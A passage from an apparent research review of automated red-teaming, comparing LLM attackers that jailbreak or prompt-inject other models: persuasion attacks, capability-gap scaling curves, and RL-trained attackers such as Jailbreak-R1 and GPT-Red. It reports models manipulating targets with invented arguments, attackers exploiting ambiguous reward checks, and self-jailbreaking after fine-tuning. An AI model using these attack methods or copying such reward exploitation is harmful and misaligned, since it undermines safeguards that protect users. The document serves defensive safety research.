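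There were two exceptions. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes agreed to help and then went back to refusing, though the version released four months later agreed to attack. OpenAI's o3 also reconsidered, but mostly after the target had replied, when the attack was already done.

The other exception was DeepSeek-R1. Its chain of thought showed that it had misinterpreted the task as a request to carry out the harmful request itself, so it refused. In the Hagendorff study, DeepSeek-R1 reached the top score on more items than any other attacker. Because the same model went from unusable to best with different instructions, rankings of attacker models based on one set of instructions call for caution.

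*ATTCK-R* (2026) describes two ways an attacker's refusal can spoil an automated test. Llama 3.3 70B, used as the attacker, sometimes refused outright and ignored the required output format, so the program couldn't continue. At other times it followed the format but wrote no actual attack. The second failure is harder to notice because the two models keep exchanging messages and the target appears to be resisting. Only attackers from the Qwen3 family were usable, although Qwen3 235B had been the weakest attacker in the Hagendorff study.

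A simple formula shows what these failures do to the results. If $c$ is the share of conversations in which the attacker makes a genuine attempt, and $s$ is the success rate in those conversations, then

$$\text{measured success rate} = c \times s.$$

A low result can mean that the target is robust (low $s$) or that the attacker wouldn't take part (low $c$). Researchers need to report $c$ separately to tell these two cases apart.

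Fine-tuning a model to write attacks makes it refuse less often but doesn't eliminate refusals. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. He then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write them. The fine-tuned model still refused three times in the main experiment, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those refusals made Gemini look slightly more robust than it was.

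The fine-tuned attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations with three leading commercial models: two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, and one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The sample is far too small to rank the targets. Three of the four successes came on the first message, which suggests that gradual persuasion was not the main reason the attacks worked.

### Tests on models from 2026

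Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Hagendorff study or a reply to it. The closest later experiment is by Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*. They used Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 as both attackers and targets. The attacker had five turns to get the target to write a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the Holocaust. There were six topics and ten conversations for each topic and pairing. The table shows how often the target wrote the essay:

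| Attacker | Target: Opus 4.7 | Target: Qwen3.5-397B | Target: Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 65% | 40% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 58% | 28% | 15% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30% | 5% | 0% |

The success rate across all 540 conversations was about 29%. Hagendorff and colleagues counted a topic as a success if it succeeded at least once in any pairing, and by that measure the rate would be 100%. Even Holocaust denial would count as a success, because one of its 90 conversations produced an essay.

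As in the Hagendorff study, the attackers' instructions suggested a fallback for refusals. Opus 4.7 also made arguments that weren't in its instructions, such as telling the target that other AI systems accept the same request. This is better evidence of initiative than in the 2025 study, although it comes from the researchers' reading of selected conversations.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured $c$ by checking whether the attacker's first message requested the essay. It contained the request in all of Grok 4.20's conversations, 97% of Opus 4.7's, and 73% of Qwen3.5-397B's. For Qwen, the share was 43% on race and intelligence and zero on the Holocaust. Qwen's attacks on race and intelligence succeeded in 7 of 30 conversations, or 23%. If all seven successes came from the 13 conversations that opened with the request, the success rate for genuine attempts was 54%.

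The check isn't perfect. The only essay denying the Holocaust came from a conversation with Qwen3.5 as the attacker, so either Qwen3.5 made the request later or one of the labels was wrong. Qwen3.5 also judged the essays and classified the attackers' messages.

Some of the successes required no persuasion. As the target, Opus 4.7 wrote an essay in its first reply in 17% of conversations, often with a disclaimer, and the judge counted essays with disclaimers as successes. These essays are also a different kind of harm from step-by-step instructions for a crime, so the 29% isn't comparable with rates on HarmBench. The experiment didn't compare the same attacker with reasoning on and off.

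At least one 2026 result suggests a much stronger defence. The attack in *Jailbreak-Zero* succeeded on 14.0% of HarmBench examples when GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, 23.0% when it used low reasoning and none when it used medium reasoning. The rise between the first two settings suggests that more reasoning does not always make a target safer.

### Is there an "alignment regression"?

Hagendorff and colleagues use this term for a process in which each generation of more capable models weakens the safety of earlier ones. The preprint describes new reasoning models being used against older models that don't reason. The journal version broadens this to more capable models undermining less capable ones. In both versions, the older model itself doesn't change, but attackers get better at finding prompts it doesn't refuse.

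Testing this would require attackers from several generations and a fixed set of targets. The Hagendorff study used four attackers from four companies, all from about the same time, so it can't show a trend. Among its targets, Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, resisted attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so newer models were not always safer. The study does establish that several widely available models could and would attack others, which is a precondition for the process.

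Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves on 50 HarmBench behaviours and found that success rates rose over 12 months by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. Because the attacker and the target change together in a self-attack, a higher rate could mean a better attacker, a weaker target or a greater willingness to attack.

Nogueira and colleagues held the attacker fixed and changed the target. Opus 4.7 succeeded 95% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, but 48% against Qwen3.5-4B, which is newer and smaller. Against the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the rate was only slightly lower, at 40%. Newer safety training therefore seems to have protected the targets much more than size did. Even a copy of Qwen2.5-7B succeeded against it 78% of the time. Attackers may be improving, but so are some targets, and anyone claiming that safety is getting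 worse overall has to weigh one against the other. Panfilov and colleagues make that comparison across many more attacker-target pairs.

A safety reminder can also give targets some protection without retraining. In the journal version, the researchers added a fixed reminder to every message to the target and used DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker on ten random items. Only five of 900 attacks drew a top-scoring response, and the mean score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 in the main experiment. The researchers didn't measure whether the reminder also made targets refuse harmless requests. They also left the attacker's instructions unchanged, so the test doesn't show how well the reminder works against an attacker instructed to get around it.

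A separate finding concerns models whose own refusals weaken with no attacker involved. Schneier (2026), in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, quotes the abstract of a paper on "self-jailbreaking". After training on harmless mathematics or programming problems, some open reasoning models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes by assuming an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data was enough to prevent this.

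## Attacker strength against target strength: the 600-pair study

Better attackers make an unchanged model easier to break, but each new generation of targets may be harder for the same attackers to break. To weigh these two effects, Panfilov and colleagues ran the same attacks with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They fitted a curve that predicts the attack success rate from the difference in general ability between the two models.

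The first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, appeared in May 2025 and covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR, covers more pairs and replaces "Laws" in the title with "Trends". The weaker word suits the evidence better because individual targets fall far from the curve.

### The experiment

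The 29 targets included closed reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers were not reasoning models, and the team had removed their refusals beforehand, so a low score shows a lack of skill rather than unwillingness. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench.

The team used four attacks: PAIR, TAP, PAP (Persuasive Adversarial Prompts) and Crescendo. PAP rewrites a request using a human persuasion technique and takes no feedback from the target. Crescendo begins a conversation with harmless questions and escalates gradually.

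As a measure of general ability, Panfilov and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, from physics to psychology. They compared scores on a log-odds scale. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its log-odds are

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a much bigger step (0.75) than going from 50% to 55% (0.20). This makes sense because the first change halves the number of wrong answers and the second removes only a tenth of them.

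### The capability-gap curve

The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's:

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \text{logit}(\text{target's score}).$$

The predicted attack success rate then follows from

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k \times \text{gap} + b.$$

Panfilov and colleagues fitted $k$ and $b$ separately for each target and reported medians of $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. The slope $k$ sets how quickly success rises with the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when the two scores are equal.

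Suppose the attacker scores 0.62 and the target 0.85. Their log-odds are 0.490 and 1.735, so the gap is −1.245. Multiplying by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives −2.94, which converts to a success rate of about 5%. The table shows this case, its reverse and a pair with equal scores. The last column repeats the calculation with $b$ positive, for reasons explained next.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR with $b = -0.79$ | ASR with $b = +0.79$ |
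|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | 5% | 20% |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 80% | 95% |

Doubling the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's multiplies the odds of a successful attack by $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3. Because $b = -0.79$, an attacker needs to be clearly stronger than its target to succeed half the time. Against a target that scores 0.85, it would need to score about 0.90.

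### Is the intercept really negative?

The minus sign may be an error. Panfilov and colleagues also list the fit for each target, and most of those intercepts are positive: 0.73 for o3, 0.92 for o4-mini and 0.30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With these values, an attacker with the same score as its target would succeed about 67%, 72% and 57% of the time. The paper also describes an attacker that matches its target as highly effective, which fits poorly with a 31% success rate.

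The list of fits is unchanged from the first version, which used only two of the four attacks, so the two sets of numbers may come from different data. Alternatively, a sign may be misprinted. Either way, the slope is the same, and success falls as the target becomes stronger relative to the attacker. The sign of $b$ affects how much stronger the target has to be for success to fall to a given level. Reversing it moves the curve by about 0.9 on the log-odds scale, roughly the distance between scores of 0.70 and 0.85.

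The source of the MMLU-Pro scores could also inflate the intercepts for closed targets. The team tested the open attackers without letting them write out a chain of thought, but took the closed models' scores from model cards and the benchmarking site vals.ai. A reasoning model like o3 reasons before it answers, so the comparison makes the attackers look weaker than they are. If an attacker scores 0.50 without a chain of thought and would score 0.62 with one, correcting this would raise its log-odds by 0.49 and lower the fitted intercept by $1.73 \times 0.49$, or about 0.85. The intercept for o3 would then fall from 0.73 to about −0.12.

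The mismatch in scoring could produce the positive intercepts for o3 and o4-mini even with no real difference in safety. Taken at face value, the intercepts mean that both models were easier to break than a typical target at the same measured gap, which would suggest that reasoning had made them less safe.

### How much of the curve is about the target?

The formula looks as if it gives equal weight to attacker and target, but the fits support the two halves unequally. For a single target with log-odds $t$, facing attackers with log-odds $a$, the formula can be rewritten as

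$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,a + (b - k\,t).$$

The part in brackets is the same for every attacker, so $t$ could be any number and $b$ would adjust to compensate. A good fit for one target therefore shows that better attackers do better against it, but not whether the target's own ability matters. That depends on whether $b$ stays about the same across targets.

The intercept varies a good deal. The intercepts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini differ by 0.62, which at the median slope has the same effect as raising an attacker's score from 0.50 to about 0.59.

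The early Llama models are the clearest outliers. Llama 2 had already resisted PAIR unusually well for a model of its modest ability, probably because of its heavy safety training, which general benchmarks don't measure. More capable targets also tend to be newer, and their developers have had longer to learn from published attacks. Some of the apparent protection from capability may therefore come from safety training that improved over the same period.

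Evidence from much smaller models fits this reading. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) measured how much computation an attack needs against models of different sizes, starting from 7.6 million parameters. It found that larger models weren't consistently more robust unless they had safety training. Size isn't the same as capability, but the result is a reason to doubt that capability alone makes models robust.

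The low end of the curve is also noisy, because there were only 50 behaviours. An attacker that succeeds on two of them has log-odds of −3.18 and one that succeeds on four has −2.44, so two lucky results move a point about as much as raising the attacker's score from 0.50 to 0.61. An attacker that never succeeds has no finite log-odds, so any fit has to leave it out or adjust its success rate. The 600 pairs also amount to far fewer than 600 independent observations, because the same attackers, targets and behaviours recur.

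### What makes a good attacker

The evidence about attackers is firmer. Averaged over targets, an attacker's success rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. Panfilov and colleagues report a high correlation, though they give it as above 0.88 in their introduction and above 0.84 in their results.

A target that never changes becomes steadily more exposed as attackers improve. For a deployed model that scores 0.75, the curve with $b = -0.79$ predicts that an attacker at 0.60 would succeed on 12% of behaviours, and an attacker at 0.85 on 58%. Panfilov and colleagues also conclude that existing systems become more exposed as open models improve, and this is the most defensible part of the "alignment regression" idea. Safety need not get worse from one generation to the next, however. If attackers and targets improve by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the gap stays constant and so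 does the predicted success rate.

Scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, which include psychology, predict an attacker's success better than scores on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues connect this to persuasion and recommend that developers measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The link is plausible because all four attacks work mainly by persuading the target in ordinary language, and knowing how people respond to flattery or authority is probably more useful for that than knowing chemistry.

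But this finding could partly come from the way the team tested the attackers. Working through a problem in steps helps a lot with physics and mathematics and less with recalling a fact about psychology. If the attackers had to answer without a chain of thought, their science scores may measure their ability poorly, which would weaken the scores' correlation with other results. A model that is good at one subject is also usually good at the others, so to show that social skill itself matters, researchers would need to train an attacker in persuasion without improving it elsewhere and see whether it jailbreaks more targets.

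### A better judge or a better attacker?

A developer with a fixed budget could spend it on a stronger attacker or on a stronger judge to guide the search. Panfilov and colleagues found that a stronger judge is better at picking the most promising prompt from those the attacker has already written, but its feedback doesn't lead the attacker to write better ones.

How much the judge's choice matters depends on how many prompts the tester checks. If an attacker writes 25 prompts and one works, a tester who checks all 25 will record a success whichever prompt the judge preferred, but a tester who checks only the judge's top choice will record a success only if the judge picked the one that works. So a good judge is much more useful to an attacker who can submit only one prompt than to one who can submit them all.

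In Mehrotra and colleagues' tests, TAP's performance collapsed with a weak evaluator because the evaluator kept stopping searches by mistake, so this isn't a real exception. Once a judge is good enough to avoid this, a better one seems to add little. Adversarial Reasoning is a more serious exception, because its feedback did seem to improve the prompts. But that feedback came from the target's token probabilities and compared several prompts at once, so it contained more information than a judge's score.

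The choice of attack also mattered. Of the four, TAP did best across large capability gaps, which makes it the most useful for testing a model with a weaker one. Its branching search can make up for some bad prompts by discarding them, but TAP still did far worse in Sabbaghi and colleagues' tests when the weaker Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker.

### Will human red-teamers lose their effectiveness?

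Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast the future of manual red-teaming. Human ability is roughly fixed, while models keep improving. If people are like any other attacker, target models will eventually be so much more capable than human red-teamers that manual red-teaming will find little.

The table shows the median curve's values for an attacker that stays at 0.85 while its targets improve. The 0.85 is an example, not an estimate of what people would score.

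| Target's score | ASR with $b = -0.79$ | ASR with $b = +0.79$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 68% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 45% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 21% |

Both columns fall, but the sign of the intercept $b$ is uncertain and makes a big practical difference. An attacker at 0.85 is already fairly weak against a target at 0.90 if $b$ is negative, but still jailbreaks it half the time if $b$ is positive.

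The last rows also depend on the benchmark's least reliable range. In the first column, the predicted rate drops by more than two-thirds between 0.90 and 0.95. If a few percent of the exam's answer keys are wrong, scores in that range partly measure which models give the same wrong answers as the key. Scores also stop rising near full marks even if models keep improving, so the gap can't measure further progress without a harder exam.

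A more basic problem is that the forecast rates people on a scale built for language models. Attackers in the study with high exam scores also tend to have high success rates because the same training produced both. A skilled human red-teamer might do badly on an exam covering 14 university subjects and still be excellent at jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people devised strategies that automated pipelines don't readily find. If jailbreaking depends mainly on social skill, the overall exam score may also understate people's ability.

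People aren't limited to 25 attempts either. If an attacker succeeds on 5% of behaviours within 25 attempts, the best-of-N formula gives about 64% for 500 attempts ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), although uneven difficulty would lower that, perhaps by a lot. A predicted 5% applies only to the first 25 attempts, and paid testers often work on one target for weeks. They also learn from one goal to the next and share what they find. They can use language models to draft and revise their prompts too, in which case the attacker's ability isn't fixed.

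Results with human attackers are mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* cites an early study by Ganguli and colleagues (2022) in which larger models were more robust to human red-teaming. That result is consistent with the forecast, but the study covered only three model sizes. OpenAI's 40 red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts when o1-preview reasoned for longest. However, the human participants in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues broke every defence they faced in 2025.

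The forecast is probably right that people will need more time per jailbreak. The claim that they will become ineffective needs much more evidence than this curve, because the study did not test human attackers and the relation between exam scores and jailbreaking skill may not hold for people.

### What the curve implies about reasoning attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate. The 600-pair results are evidence against the strong form of that claim, because ordinary chat models often succeeded against less capable targets. A simpler explanation for at least part of reasoning models' advantage may be that reasoning training makes them more capable in general, and more capable models are better attackers.

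Suppose reasoning training raises an attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 0.76 to 0.84. Against a target that scores 0.85, the curve with $b = -0.79$ gives a success rate of 14% before the training and 28% after it. In this example, the training would double the success rate solely by raising the attacker's score.

A fair test would compare a reasoning attacker with a chat model that has the same exam score. If the two do equally well, general ability explains the difference. If the reasoning model does better, something else is helping, such as planning privately before each message. The testers would have to measure both scores in the mode each model uses to attack, or they would repeat the mismatch between open attackers and closed targets.

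Existing results don't settle the matter, and some fit the curve badly. DeepSeek-R1 is far more capable than Mixtral but did no better in PAIR's loop, and Qwen3 235B, another strong reasoning model, was the weakest of Hagendorff's four attackers. Both models still had their refusals intact, and their instructions may not have suited them. General ability seems to set a rough limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a poor set-up can leave it well short of that limit.

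Attackers trained specifically to jailbreak could succeed much more often than the curve predicts, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's attacks without raising its exam score, which leaves the measured gap unchanged. None of the 600 pairs tests this.

### The same question on models from 2026

The curve describes models from 2025 and earlier. Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives some indication of how well the idea holds up, because it used small open models to attack much stronger targets. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attacked both Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a newer 27-billion-parameter model attacked Fable 5.1.

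The overall success rates are about what a large gap between attacker and target would produce. TAP's 8.5% on Opus 4.8 corresponds to a gap of about −0.9, and its 5.0% on Fable 5 to about −1.2 (again with $b = -0.79$). If the attacker scored 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, the targets would have to score about 0.88 and 0.91, which are reasonable scores for leading models. This is only a rough consistency check, because Franco used different requests and a stricter panel of judges, so the success rates aren't directly comparable with the HarmBench ones.

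PAP's results are harder to reconcile with a single capability gap. The table covers only prompts that received an answer, because Fable 5 returned nothing at all to many of TAP's:

| Target | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 12.1% | 9.5% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced the same attacker. TAP succeeded about equally often against both, which would put them at about the same gap in strength from the attacker. But PAP succeeded more than four times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5, so one number per pair can't account for both results. The two models seem about equally vulnerable to a search, but Opus 4.8 seems more vulnerable to a single persuasive message.

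Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but did worse against both TAP and PAP. The change of attacker is an obvious possible explanation. Counting all prompts, TAP's success rate rose from 5.0% to 8.8%. According to the curve, an increase in the attacker's score from 0.75 to 0.81 could have caused that rise with no change in the target. PAP's rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, which would require an increase from 0.75 to about 0.94. That is hard to believe because the new attacker is a slightly smaller model. The curve comes from attacks with up to 25 attempts, so it may not apply well to one-shot persuasion. But a much better attacker should have raised TAP's success rate by more. It is more likely that Fable 5.1 is easier to persuade, although the new attacker may also have been especially good at persuasion.

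The judge also complicates the TAP comparison. A separate model (Qwen3.7 Max) scored responses during the search for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the attacker itself scored them for Fable 5.1. The final panel confirmed 59.9% of the successes flagged on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those flagged on Fable 5.1. It confirmed 393 successes on Fable 5, so the first scorer must have flagged about 656, and each false alarm could have ended a search that still had attempts left. If all of those searches had eventually succeeded, TAP's rate on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, almost the same as on Fable 5.1. That upper limit is surely too high, but the scorer could explain some of the apparent decline in robustness under TAP.

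The three models were also weak on different subjects. Opus 4.8 failed more often on technical requests such as writing exploits, where both Fable models had failure rates close to zero. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, and Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation. A general exam score can help predict roughly how often a given attacker will succeed, but not on which kinds of request.

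## GPT-Red and attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attackers in the 600-pair study were general-purpose models following written instructions. A developer can also train a model to attack, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attempts. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, and their attacker became more effective but also repetitive. Since 2025, several groups have applied the idea to models that plan in writing before they attack. The largest project is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and uses to make its products harder to attack. Most of the evidence about GPT-Red concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

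### Why instructions may not be enough

OpenAI describes two common faults in automated red-teamers: they repeat strategies that people already know, or they produce new ones that don't work. Many models also refuse to attack at all. Removing an attacker's refusals solves only that last problem, as Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft found. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), they used three versions of Qwen2.5-14B to attack GPT-4.1 on HarmBench behaviours:

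| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |

The version without refusals did slightly worse than the original, while training more than doubled the single-message success rate. The attacker was trained against GPT-4.1, but it also succeeded 82% to 88.5% of the time in conversations with three models not used in its training.

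The effect was larger still for the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B, which began with a success rate of 0.5% because it often classified the task as adversarial and censored its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for chains of thought that were short, on topic and focused on carrying out the attack. The self-censorship stopped after about ten training steps, and the final success rate was 71.0%. A reasoning model's poor results as an attacker may therefore reflect self-censorship or a lack of training.

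### Jailbreak-R1: rewarding success and variety

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one of the first attackers of this kind, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The attacker writes a strategy and then a prompt, and the target sees only the prompt. Telling the original model to think first didn't improve its attacks, but thinking did help after the model had learned from examples.

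The training has three stages:

1. **Cold start.** The attacker learns to imitate about 2,000 examples, each with a plan and a prompt. Without this stage it knows too little about jailbreaking to explore well.
2. **Warm-up.** The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal. It earns a reward for keeping to the goal and for making the prompts different from one another. There is no target yet.
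3. **Enhanced jailbreak.** A target answers the prompts and a judge decides which ones worked. The first target is a deliberately weakened model, and two less weakened ones follow.

In the third stage, the reward for a prompt is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + v & \text{if the prompt works,}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

$v$ is the prompt's rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much its wording and meaning differ from those of the other prompts in its group. A successful prompt can get up to twice the reward for being unusual, but an unusual prompt that fails gets none.

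Guo and colleagues used weakened targets because the learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each prompt's reward with the average for its group, which here had six prompts. If all six fail, every reward is zero and the attacker learns nothing. When they trained against the ordinary target from the start, the reward never rose steadily. The variety term helps when all six prompts succeed, because it still gives them different rewards.

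They compared the result with PAIR and TAP on HarmBench, using eight targets:

| | PAIR | TAP | Jailbreak-R1, no cold start | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 42.1% | 45.6% | 55.9% | 65.2% |
| Average attempts per success | 2.34 | 2.42 | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Diversity score against GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The version that skipped the cold start succeeded less often and with less varied prompts. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning settles on a few successful attacks if the attacker starts with little knowledge.

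Jailbreak-R1's lead over PAIR and TAP is probably smaller than it looks. Guo and colleagues allowed at most five attempts, while PAIR's designers recommended up to 90. However, Jailbreak-R1 also led in a test with 20 attempts. More seriously, the sources of its training goals include 397 HarmBench items, so the attacker was probably trained on some of the test goals. None of the eight targets was a reasoning model.

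Jailbreak-R1 also can't use the target's reply to revise its prompt. It is a best-of-N attack, so its later attempts are useful because they differ from the earlier ones. Extra training against Llama-2-7B raised the success rate on that model by 3.8% but lowered it on Llama-3-8B by 4.3%, which suggests that some of what an attacker learns is specific to its target.

### Goals the attacker hasn't practised

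An attacker that works only on familiar goals is of limited use to a developer worried about a new kind of harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tested whether an attacker could handle goals it had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on some of the goals from a list in the toolkit garak and held back the rest. For each training goal, a larger model wrote a scoring guide, which a judge used to decide the reward.

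| Goals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| Held back | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The success rate rose by 51 points on the familiar goals and by less than 9 on the new ones. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A judge with the same kind of guide scored the familiar goals, while garak's own detectors scored the new ones, so the attacker may have learned what the guides reward. On some of the new goals, both versions scored zero because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector checks for. But the attacker also seems to have overfitted. Its results on the familiar goals were best after three passes through the training data, while its success on some new goals peaked earlier.

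Padmakumar and colleagues also tried a reward for variety. It improved the attacker in some runs but made training less stable, and other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. Rewarding variety, as Jailbreak-R1 does, is therefore not a dependable fix.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

In the methods described so far, the target stays fixed or changes on a schedule. In co-training, the target also learns from each attack, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between the two models, updating each for ten steps at a time. They rewarded the target for safe answers to attacks and for helpful answers to harmless requests. The reward for helpful answers, like the one in TARS, discourages the target from refusing every request.

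They trained the attacker alone first because, if both models start from scratch, the defender quickly dominates. Deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so almost every attack fails and neither model has much to learn from. Skipping this step raised the defender's average failure rate on all four safety tests.

The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker was either the same size or twice as large:

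| Test | Original defender | Trained against 7B attacker | Trained against 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks that succeed | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training against a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. But in the last row of the table, the defender trained against the larger attacker refused about 11% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 4% for the defender trained against the smaller one, so some of its extra safety may come from refusing more prompts in general. The attacks in the table also come from fixed benchmarks, and an attacker that adapted to the trained defender might have succeeded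 more often.

The attackers still collapsed onto a narrow set of framings. Two techniques for keeping a model's word choices random didn't prevent this, because a model can vary its wording while using the same trick. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this collapse may be why the defender improved least on "Do Anything Now" prompts, a style of attack that probably rarely appeared in its training.

### How GPT-Red learns

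Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea at a far larger scale in *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red starts from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they call it the largest documented safety training run.

The method is self-play, in which attacker and defenders train at the same time, each against the other. One round of the prompt-injection version goes like this:

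1. The program picks a task, such as a research or coding job, and a defender model to do it.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks and tries them on the defender.
4. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the program discards the trial runs.
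5. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
6. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
7. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the original task. Both models then learn from the result.

Jailbreak-R1 lacked step 3. GPT-Red can call the defender as a tool, revise its draft and call it again. It can also write code that tests many variations at once. Sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens as well. An outside attacker with black-box access would see much less.

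The validity checks in step 5 keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's instructions. Some tasks also limit the length of the attack or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. A mix of ordinary code and language models enforces these rules. Without the checks, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out, and the defenders would waste training on learning to resist them.

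The checks can still be exploited. In tasks where code decides whether the defender broke a rule, trained attackers often looked for requests on which the rule was ambiguous. The code then recorded a violation even though the defender had responded fairly reasonably. This is the same problem as a false positive from a judge, except that here both models are also trained on the mistake.

### Why many defenders prevent collapse

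In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training against many defenders, especially defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one may fail on another, so the attacker does better by probing each defender for its particular weaknesses.

They checked this with an attacker trained against nine fixed models, replaying the attacks that had worked on each model against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, as one would expect if the attacker had tailored them to each model. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were good at breaking that defender but worse against others, and more likely to collapse.

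Unlike Rainbow Teaming's archive or Jailbreak-R1's variety reward, this approach doesn't require anyone to define what counts as a different attack, because that depends on which attacks the defenders resist. However, the transfer test used an early training run, and the claim that the finished GPT-Red's attacks are highly varied is based on people reading them, not on a measured score.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

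*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI paper on trained attackers, distinguishes jailbreaks, which try to get severely unsafe content out of a model, from indirect injections, which can aim for any behaviour the user didn't want, even a reply in the wrong language. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, but in an indirect injection the attacker is whoever wrote the email or web page, and the user is usually the victim. GPT-Red also trains on direct injections, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the company that deployed the model.

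This makes injection easier to train against than jailbreaks. A program can often check whether the defender sent a file or revealed a password. It is also usually clear that the defender should ignore the inserted instructions and finish the original task. With a jailbreak, the defender has to assess whether the request itself is acceptable, and the judge has to rate how harmful the answer is.

GPT-Red's jailbreak environments start from a user's conversation, which the attacker tries to steer towards forbidden help over one or more turns. A rubric scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Because the rubric gives partial credit, the attacker can learn from partial success.

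Two filters stop the attacker from earning an easy reward:

- The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a change of form, such as a translation. The user would learn nothing new from the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found many apparent jailbreaks of roughly this kind in their tests of translated requests.
- The second rejects attacks that don't look like something a user might plausibly write.

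The second filter removes gibberish, so the defender gets no practice here against strings like GCG's, which a real attacker could send. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks using images. They give no separate success rate for its jailbreaks.

### Evidence that querying and training help

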